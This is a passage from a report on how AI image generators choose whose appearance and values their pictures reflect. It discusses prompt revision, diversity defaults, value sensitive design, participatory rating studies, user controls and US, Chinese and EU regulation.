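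An off switch for prompt revision would help people who have a particular picture in mind, like the participants who matched a target better when GPT-4 mostly left their prompts alone. But most users will probably never use it, and the pictures it produces would still not be neutral, because they would reflect whatever the image model learned to draw. The switch should also leave protections for other people in place. Fiannaca and colleagues want filters that users can adjust, and their argument is strong for someone choosing their own words but much weaker for someone who wants to undress a coworker in a photograph, because the coworker bears the risk.

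Adopting all three remedies would answer most of the charge of disrespect. The instruction about real people would not satisfy the first two. A company may have good reasons not to depict a named person, but it can tell the user so instead of drawing a stranger without explanation.

Conitzer and Leben also consider the more radical option of giving the model no corrective instructions, so that everyone can see how biased its data are. But most people who see the biased pictures are not looking for evidence about training data. A company could publish figures for the uncorrected model and still correct what users get.

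### Pictures of a more equal world

Some critics who want more equality also dislike pictures that show it as already achieved. Di Cara and Woodgate report that members of the Data Ethics Club thought Gemini's pictures glossed over historical injustices that still have effects today. Their report adds that such pictures can seem tokenistic and make excluded people feel even further removed. *Why your businesses fell for the AI inclusion illusion*, a column in the London newspaper City AM, calls synthetic representation "a fake substitute for real inclusion".

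Steering pictures towards equal representation could hide a real inequality, as figures from Conitzer and Leben show. Black Americans are about 14% of the US population but only 6% of its doctors. If a generator gave each of the census's five racial groups an equal chance, 20% of the doctors it pictured would be Black, more than three times the real share. Someone who knew the profession only from these pictures would not know that anything needed fixing.

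But an uncorrected generator might show fewer than 6%, which makes the profession look even more closed than it is. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with financial managers suggested that such pictures may help to keep it closed. Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) describes aid organisations generating stereotyped pictures of Black children in misery, which then add to the similar images already online. "Simply looking away will not help", according to the version of the article in The Elephant.

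Neither side has much evidence about the size of these effects. Sim and colleagues found no clear benefit from balanced pictures, and their studies did not test whether such pictures make people complacent about inequality. The answer probably depends on what the picture is meant to show. A picture of a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955 is meant to show injustice, so seating passengers of different races together would defeat its purpose. A picture of "a doctor" on an appointment card is not meant to show who practises medicine. But a company that puts an invented, varied workforce on its recruitment page misleads applicants if its real staff look nothing like that. Most of the blame then lies with the company, although the generator made the deception easy.

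Context also affects whether people see a picture as tokenism. Shaw and colleagues mention the widely acclaimed musical *Hamilton*, in which actors of colour play the Founding Fathers. Its audience knows that the casting is a deliberate reinterpretation, whereas Gemini's users got something similar without asking for it or being told why.

People may judge a well-meant picture more harshly when they learn that AI made it. A summary by ARF, an advertising research body, describes experiments in which people who learned that the Black models in advertisements were AI-generated sometimes thought less of the brand and doubted its commitment to diversity. The researchers found no similar effect for white models. Viewers seem to treat a picture of a Black person in an advertisement as a sign that the company hired a Black model.

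### When better inclusion does harm

Taylor and colleagues warn that including a group can also make the technology's harms worse, whereas most complaints about exclusion assume that a group gains when a model learns to draw it well. Women were unusually common in the captions of LAION's highest-scoring pictures. The researchers expect that a predictor that brings more pictures of women into training data risks worsening the abuse women already suffer through image generators, such as fake nudes made without their consent.

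Artists have a similar problem. The top 25 web domains supplied about 52% of the highest-scoring subset, compared with 36% of the larger collection. Many of the domains new to the top 25 were sites such as DeviantArt and SmugMug, where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. High scores made their pictures more likely to be used, without anyone asking their permission, to train models that compete with them, and brought them no benefit.

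Labelled photographs of a minority, collected so that a generator depicts its members properly, could also aid surveillance by helping to train software that picks them out of a crowd. Using invented faces might avoid the need to photograph anyone, but Whitney and Norman (2024) warn in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that synthetic data has its own dangers, including "diversity-washing" and getting around people's consent.

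The caution about sexual images is plausible but untested. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the commercial tools people use for abuse were trained on LAION's data. The content of the pictures probably matters more than their number. A model would learn little about naked bodies from a thousand photographs of women performing surgery, and more from as many swimwear photographs. Leaving a group out of the training data does not reliably protect it, because someone who wants to abuse a particular woman can upload her photograph or retrain an open-weight model. Everyone else in the group also loses ordinary pictures, such as the bride in a red sari.

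This objection is therefore strongest against collecting more pictures from wherever they can be found, and much weaker against changing defaults, since reweighting existing data or revising prompts requires no new photographs. A developer who does need new photographs can pay for them and agree on their use with the people shown. That is slower and more expensive than copying them from websites, and some communities may still refuse.

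### A few companies, pictures everywhere

A default could be fair, openly disclosed and easy to override, and still be worrying because it reaches so many people. If a thousand illustrators were each asked to draw "a teacher", they would bring their own habits, and some of their prejudices would cancel out. A single generator would apply the same defaults to all thousand requests. *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* notes that powerful companies in the global North own most of these tools, and questions whether the tools can resolve centuries of exploitation, however well their makers adjust them.

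More competition is the obvious remedy. Under what Fisher and colleagues call "neutrality through diversity", each system may lean one way as long as the systems lean in different directions and users can choose among them. They trace the idea to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that good ideas prevail through competition. Africa Is a Country expects people in Africa and its diaspora to build better tools of their own, and says some already are.

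But more brands do not guarantee more variety. Six systems from different developers all drew families setting their household rules together, perhaps because developers use similar pictures and ratings. Taylor and colleagues also point out that companies want to claim their model is the best overall, so they have little incentive to admit that different models suit different tastes. One exception is Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, which its developers built to handle Chinese visual elements well. Taylor and colleagues suggest describing what a score measures, such as photorealism, instead of calling it beauty. Customers could then choose a style without anyone declaring it the best.

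Large buyers can also push the market towards uniformity. If developers sell everybody the same version of a product that they build for the US government, the government's idea of neutrality will reach people who never voted for it. Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors what they changed to comply with other countries' rules.

If the tools did differ, users might sort themselves by outlook. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer language models that reinforce their own views. Conservatives could use one image generator and progressives another, each getting pictures of families, bosses and weddings that confirm what they already think. Fisher and colleagues propose a label, like those on food, that would list a system's leanings and the sources of its bias. For an image generator, it might give the share of women among the doctors it draws and the kinds of weddings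 it depicts. People could use such a label as easily to avoid a different view as to find one.

Sorting may do less damage with pictures than with chatbots. A chatbot's answer usually goes to the person who asked, but many generated pictures end up in advertisements, magazines and other people's posts, where viewers don't choose the generator. If editors used tools with different defaults, their readers could see a wider range of pictures even if each editor used only one tool. Social media feeds that show people only like-minded posts would weaken this effect.

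A single tool can also offer variety, as the agonistic version did by presenting several interpretations of the same request. This takes more of the user's time, so a company that competes on speed may not want to offer it.

Competition does not protect people who appear in pictures but don't use the tools. A customer who dislikes DignifAI's idea of decency can use another generator, but switching does not help a woman whose photograph DignifAI altered.

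## Who should choose the values, and how?

Developers who follow the method called value sensitive design have to consider *indirect stakeholders* from the start, including people like the woman whose photograph DignifAI altered.

### Value sensitive design

Value Sensitive Design dates from the mid-1990s, according to *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define direct stakeholders as people who use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as everyone else it affects. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but gave too little thought to patients and their privacy.

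Designers carry out three kinds of investigation, going back and forth between them:

- *Conceptual.* They work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake, what each value means and how to handle conflicts.
- *Empirical.* They study people through interviews, surveys or experiments, and check whether what people do matches what they say.
- *Technical.* They examine which values the existing technology helps or hinders, or build something that serves a value better.

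Friedman's work on cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a visitor, used all three. Her team first worked out that informed consent requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then compared versions of two web browsers from 1995 to 1999 and found that the default settings still accepted every cookie without notifying the user. They redesigned a third browser, Mozilla, so that people could see and manage cookies as they arrived. After testing, they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent start answering without thinking. An image generator that asked about age, sex and ethnicity before every picture would have the same problem.

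### An example: depicting disability

Suppose a developer has to decide what its generator should draw for "a disabled person at work".

The conceptual investigation starts with a list of stakeholders. Direct stakeholders include an employer making a recruitment page and a disabled person illustrating a website. Indirect stakeholders include disabled people whose future colleagues will see such pictures. Since nearly everyone could be an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritizing people who are strongly affected and large groups who are somewhat affected. They also recommend representatives or advocates for people with limited cognitive abilities, who might not be able to answer a survey. They warn that personas, the invented typical users designers often work with, tend to become stereotypes. A persona called "Mark, who uses a wheelchair" could introduce the cliché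 the developer is trying to avoid.

The developer then lists harms and links them to values. In earlier research, disabled people objected to pictures of sad, lonely wheelchair users, which affect both dignity and freedom from bias. Some values conflict. Showing a wheelchair makes a disability easy to recognise, but most disabled people don't use one, and a person with epilepsy may look like anyone else in the office. A cheerful worker in a fully accessible building looks respected, but the picture leaves out the stairs that keep other people out of buildings.

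For the empirical investigation, the developer asks disabled people in several countries which pictures they want. The answers will probably differ. The Kenyan organisation of blind people mentioned earlier wanted to see blind students in education and work, whereas a campaign group elsewhere might prefer pictures that show barriers. The developer could also check which pictures each group actually uses in its leaflets.

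In the technical investigation, the developer looks for the cause of the current default. They generate several hundred pictures, check whether training captions use "disabled" mainly for wheelchair users, and test whether new captions or a different prompt revision would change the result. Friedman and colleagues advise treating a conflict of values as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between two options. A generator draws many pictures, so it could show a wheelchair in some, a hearing aid or a white cane in others, and no visible sign of disability in the rest. This variety does not help a charity that needs one instantly recognisable picture, but the charity can ask for a wheelchair.

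Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, argue that machine learning makes the method harder to apply, because a system can learn things its designers neither intended nor understand. They propose three changes:

1. *Add norms between values and technical requirements.* "Fairness" is too vague to build, so designers first translate it into a more specific norm, and then into something they can test. The norms come from seven principles for socially beneficial AI, including fairness in the particular situation and testing in small steps.
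2. *Separate values to promote from values to respect.* Values to promote become goals that the design should meet as far as possible. Values to respect become limits that it may not cross. In the example, showing a wider range of disabilities and jobs would be a goal, and never training on a patient's photograph without consent would be a limit.
3. *Continue after release.* The developer would repeat the test on several hundred pictures after each update, since a new reward for attractive faces could undo the earlier work.

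Umbrello and van de Poel also discuss where the values should come from. Friedman's group published a list of thirteen, including privacy, autonomy and courtesy, while other designers prefer to ask stakeholders. A list can miss a value that matters in a particular case, but stakeholders may not put an important value into words, and designers may overlook a crucial group. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend using both a list and stakeholders' views. They illustrate the process with a German Covid app that they analysed after its release, so the example shows how designers could apply the method but not that it leads to better products.

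### Which values should win?

Value sensitive design has no rule for cases where two groups of disabled people want incompatible pictures, or where employers want something that both groups dislike. Friedman and colleagues ask whether moral values should outweigh other preferences, such as taste, but leave the question open for each project. When no design can serve two conflicting values, they recommend discussion among the stakeholders, which the most powerful party may win. More interviews would not solve the problem because, as Friedman and colleagues accept, facts about what people value do not establish what is right. Brey (2009) classifies the method as part of computer science, not ethics. On that view, the method organises design work, and designers have to find their moral reasons elsewhere.

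One reply is that better design removes many conflicts, as variety did for some of the disability pictures. Even when a conflict remains, an alternative design can support an argument for change. Friedman and colleagues imagine a standards committee considering a protocol that threatens privacy. If designers can show a workable protocol that protects privacy, citizens and campaigners can challenge the claim that the first is the only reasonable option.

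The method also has some moral content, since it emphasises welfare, justice and rights and gives priority to people who are strongly affected. Umbrello and van de Poel add to this by treating four values from an EU expert group (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) as a minimum, and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as ends worth promoting.

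These additions make it harder for a company to choose only the values that suit it. But people who disagree about how many nurses in pictures should be men can all appeal to fairness. People who had no part in writing these lists may also ask why they should accept them.

### Principles that people who disagree could accept

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, addresses this question for AI in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

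1. Data about what people do or believe cannot settle what an AI system ought to do, because people can be mistaken.
2. No single moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Each of the leading candidates in Western philosophy has implications that are hard to accept or leaves too much undecided.
3. Even someone who found the true theory could not convince everyone by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live.
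4. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it.
5. Developers should instead look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

The last step requires people to agree only on principles for a particular subject, not on morality as a whole, and they can agree for different reasons. John Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*. A religious conservative and a feminist could both support a ban on undressing strangers in photographs, one to preserve modesty and the other to protect women's control over their own bodies.

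The third step is the most disputable. Slaveholders rejected the arguments against slavery, but that was no reason to seek a compromise with them. Gabriel is concerned with disagreement between *reasonable* beliefs, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality because earlier generations accepted serious injustices. This answers the slavery example, but someone must still decide which beliefs are reasonable.

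Gabriel also rejects the simpler idea of giving people whatever their behaviour suggests they prefer. People sometimes want things that harm themselves or others. They also adapt to deprivation, as the economist Amartya Sen observed, and may learn to expect little. A group that has mostly seen itself depicted as servants might therefore rate another such picture acceptable. This is a reason not to rely on ratings alone, even from the people depicted.

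He then considers three ways of finding fair principles. He wrote about AI in general, and this report applies his ideas to image generators.

The first approach is to start from human rights, which people in many cultures support for different reasons. Rights clearly rule out the worst pictures, such as sexual images of children and images that undress a real person without consent. But Gabriel notes that rights not to suffer harm have wide support but leave many decisions open, whereas rights to receive goods and services offer more guidance but have less support. Neither kind determines what share of nurses in generated pictures should be men. Rights can also conflict, as free expression and respect for religion do when someone asks for a picture of Muhammad.

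Published principles for AI have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of guidelines that found broad support for transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these words meant different things in different guidelines, and a large share of the guidelines came from companies and rich countries.

The second is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. People choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe, so nobody can favour their own side. Someone choosing rules for an image generator this way might turn out to be the user, a male nurse or a woman in an uploaded photograph. They would almost certainly reject a rule that let strangers undress people in photographs, because the victim would lose far more than a user whose request was refused. They would probably also reject a default that never showed some groups. The choice between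 showing men as 12% of nurses and as 50% is much less clear, because it depends on how the pictures affect viewers, and the evidence on that is thin. In practice, the developer's staff would have to imagine what people behind the veil would choose, and might attribute their own opinions to them.

The third is to combine people's actual views. Adding up preferences sounds straightforward, but it can fail even when everyone is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three possible defaults for "a nurse":

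| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Match the workforce | Equal shares | Ask every user |
| B | Equal shares | Ask every user | Match the workforce |
| C | Ask every user | Match the workforce | Equal shares |

Groups A and C prefer matching the workforce over equal shares. A and B prefer equal shares over asking every user. B and C prefer asking every user over matching the workforce. Every option therefore loses to another by two to one, and the result of a series of votes would depend on the order of the votes. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions.

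Gabriel is more hopeful about democratic procedures, in which people discuss proposals and vote on general principles, leaving the details to others. For instance, people could vote on whether a generator must disclose that it revises prompts, and let the developer choose the wording. A vote can give a rule legitimacy that a good argument alone does not. But it isn't obvious who should vote on the rules for an image generator, because its users are in many countries and many of the people in its pictures don't use it. Small groups, such as blind people in Kenya, would also lose almost any vote in which they wanted something different from everyone else.

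Gabriel suggests that developers could combine these approaches. For example, rights could protect small minorities from a majority, and a vote could settle matters that rights don't cover.

### Asking people about the pictures

Three research projects have collected a wider range of judgements than developers usually do. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, held discussions with people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of harmful pictures for DIVE, a dataset from Google. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, worked with community organisations in Montréal on pictures of parks, streets and squares.

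| Project | Who took part | What they judged | Disagreement | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues | 36 people (15 for Pakistan, 13 for India, 8 for Bangladesh) | How well pictures showed South Asian life and culture | Discussed but not measured | None to a product |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 637 raters in 30 groups by sex, age and ethnicity | How harmful 1,000 prompts and their pictures were | Agreement of 0.24 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | None to a product |
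| Mushkani and colleagues | 30 organisations, with 18 people comparing pictures | Which of two pictures was better on six criteria | About half of the final comparisons were neutral | A research version of Stable Diffusion XL |

The South Asian participants noticed problems that an outside auditor could easily miss. Asked for "Heer Ranjha", a love story from rural Punjab, DALL·E drew a man who looked like a north Indian monarch and left out the heroine. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day", which celebrates Bengali, contained Hindi text. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants complained that India stood in for the whole region, and Indian participants added that upper-caste, north Indian culture stood in for India. A Dalit academic in the study said that a prompt about a Dalit family (from the lowest group in the caste hierarchy) celebrating Diwali produced a picture of an upper-caste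 celebration.

A developer who consulted "South Asians" as one group could therefore repeat the problem at a smaller scale. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who all spoke English, may have been mainly urban and upper-class. The researchers also chose which pictures the participants saw, so they call the study community-centred rather than participatory.

DIVE measured disagreement directly by having people from at least 20 of the 30 groups rate each prompt and picture on a five-point scale of harm. Black raters tended to find the pictures more harmful to themselves than white raters did, and women more than men. When a Black rater and a white rater judged the same picture, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher score was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. The gaps narrowed to 0.53 and 0.52 when people estimated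 how harmful *others* would find the pictures.

These differences are real but small, and people within a group also disagreed a great deal. The most cohesive group, Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with outsiders was 0.24, the same as the overall figure, their agreement with one another would be only about

1.4 × 0.24 ≈ 0.34

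One young Black rater would therefore be a poor stand-in for the others.

Even so, the make-up of a panel can change its decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person panels and counted the pictures that one group would probably flag as harmful but everyone else would probably pass. Out of 450 pictures that might show bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 such pictures, or about 5% to 6%. A group of trained safety raters and two automatic classifiers missed many of the problems that other raters saw. All three passed 307 of the 450 pictures, and false negatives were most common for bias. The researchers chose pictures on which trained raters were split, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary pictures.

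Having a language model imitate each group would be cheaper. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Google model, telling it which group to represent. Its ratings correlated with those of real people at only about 0.23, where 1 would mean the same ranking. A larger model might do better, but a company that relied on this one would get ratings that mostly reflected the model rather than the group.

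In Montréal, participants had more influence over the criteria for judging images. Over two years, they suggested 634 ideas about inclusive public space and combined them into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared pairs of generated pictures, and the researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to tune Stable Diffusion XL.

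In a final test of 2,200 comparisons, annotators preferred the tuned model about 700 times and the original about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. The tuned model was therefore preferred in about 70% of the comparisons with a clear preference, but in less than a third of the total. It drew clearer walkways and more seating, but did not consistently add ramps, paving that blind people can feel underfoot or signs in several languages. Two people who joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference for either model, so the tuned pictures may have appealed mainly to people who had helped set those criteria.

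*The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the same project, treats the neutral answers as evidence of ambiguity and contested values. Some of them probably do reflect this, since inclusivity and diversity received more neutral ratings than comfort did. But an annotator may also choose neutral because two pictures look much the same. Human-written prompts led to fewer neutral ratings than prompts from a language model, probably because their pictures differed more.

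The tuning method also discarded much of the disagreement. If an annotator preferred the left picture for safety and comfort but the right one for accessibility, the software recorded only a preference for the left. It ignored neutral answers. A community can therefore spend two years expressing several values that training then reduces to one score. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using methods that keep the criteria separate or adapting versions of the model to particular groups.

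### What can users decide for themselves?

Another response to disagreement is to give users the controls. De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023), in *DiffusionWorldViewer*, built a tool for Stable Diffusion that does this in three steps:

1. The user enters a prompt, and the model draws a set of pictures.
2. Software estimates the sex, race and age of the people in them and shows the totals as charts.
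3. The user changes the proportions in the charts, and the tool steers the model towards a new set of pictures that fits them.

Unlike hidden prompt revision, this tool shows users the default before they decide whether to keep it. De Simone and colleagues tested it with 18 people of varied backgrounds, who described their thoughts as they used it. The researchers found that the tool helped users express their own viewpoints and made a hidden decision conscious. The study was small and the researchers were testing their own tool, so it can't show how many ordinary users would bother with the charts. The tool also covers only traits its software can label, so a user could change the ages of the people in an image of a classroom, but not how much say the pupils have.

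For many pictures of invented people, letting the user choose seems right. A novelist who wants an all-female crew on a ship takes nothing from anyone else. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others, and this suggests which choices a developer cannot leave to the user:

- *What happens to a real person's likeness.* The person in the photograph bears the harm of a sexual fake, so the user's consent is not enough.
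- *Whether to allow sexual pictures of children.* No user's preference can outweigh the harm.
- *Whether a picture can pass as evidence.* A realistic fake of a bank robbery affects everyone who might believe it. The developer should decide whether to mark pictures as AI-generated, because the users most likely to switch the mark off are those who want to deceive.
- *The default itself.* People who never open the controls still get one.

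Stereotypes are harder to set rules for. Someone who sets the control so that every thief is Black may be illustrating racism for a lesson or spreading it, and the developer usually can't tell which when the tool makes the picture. One such picture on a private computer does little harm, but thousands in a political campaign could do a lot. It seems reasonable to allow the individual picture, never to make that setting the default, and to act against accounts that mass-produce such pictures. This will allow some racist pictures, but blocking every such request would also block teachers who want to illustrate racism.

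### Can a government settle the question?

Governments already make some of these decisions, in different ways. The United States does so mainly as a customer. Its July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" requires neutrality and truth-seeking, which includes prioritizing historical accuracy. Agencies must write both principles into their contracts for language models, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for the removal of its system. The budget director's memo of December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It also requires vendors to supply documents such as a usage policy and to give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. For image tools, the memo applies only "where practicable".

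The principle of accuracy gives a fairly clear answer for a picture of the Founding Fathers, but not for "a doctor", because a picture could accurately reflect either the present workforce or the population that doctors come from. The president issued the order without a new law from Congress, so a later president could withdraw it.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services that offer generated images or text to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites the overthrow of the state or damages the nation's image. The same article requires them to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health when selecting training data and designing their systems. The rules combine protections that many people elsewhere would support with a ban on much political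 criticism.

There is some evidence of Chinese censorship in image generators, though the clearest examples predate the Measures. Zeyi Yang reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2022 that ERNIE-ViLG, a generator from the Chinese company Baidu, rejected "Tiananmen Square" and the names of political leaders. Chinese internet companies already had to censor content under earlier rules. Censorship in China also influenced an American product. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that Midjourney did not allow pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had explained that letting people in China use the technology mattered more than letting others make satire.

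A refusal alone does not prove that Chinese law caused it. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused most of Urman and colleagues' prompts about Chinese politics, although OpenAI does not offer its products in China. Baidu's block and Holz's explanation are better evidence because the first involves a Chinese service and the second links refusals to access to the Chinese market. Neither shows how much the 2023 Measures added to these restrictions.

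The main European laws contain no rule about who should appear in a picture. The EU's AI Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. This excludes ordinary image generators, and amendments in 2026 postponed the requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. Since August 2025, developers of large general-purpose models, which can include image models, have had to keep technical documentation that covers how they selected their data and, where applicable, how they looked for bias. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but the Act does not require developers to publish it or to show any particular mix of people. The EU directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. A European developer could therefore offer a generator that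 draws only male doctors without breaking a specific rule on representation, provided that nobody used the pictures to discriminate, for example in hiring.

An elected government has a claim to choose these values that a company lacks, because citizens can vote the government out. That claim matters most when several rules would be reasonable but everyone needs to follow the same one. If a parliament required developers to publish the share of women in their tools' pictures of common occupations, a company that preferred a different measure would still have good reason to comply, much as drivers have reason to keep to the agreed side of the road.

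But a government's authority does not make every rule it issues right. Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how people use AI there. A ban on mocking a ruler protects him from the people who are supposed to judge him, so his own approval cannot justify it. Elected governments can also mistreat minorities. If a majority voted to keep same-sex couples out of pictures of families, those couples would still have a legitimate complaint. Officials also cannot settle facts by decree. They can require a picture of a medieval king to be accurate, but historians have to work out what he looked like.

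A government's authority also ends at its border, but a generator's rules often apply beyond it. Users in Toronto or Nairobi had no say in how China treats political satire, yet Midjourney's rule applied to them too. A developer that accepts such a limit to reach users in one country could at least apply it only there.
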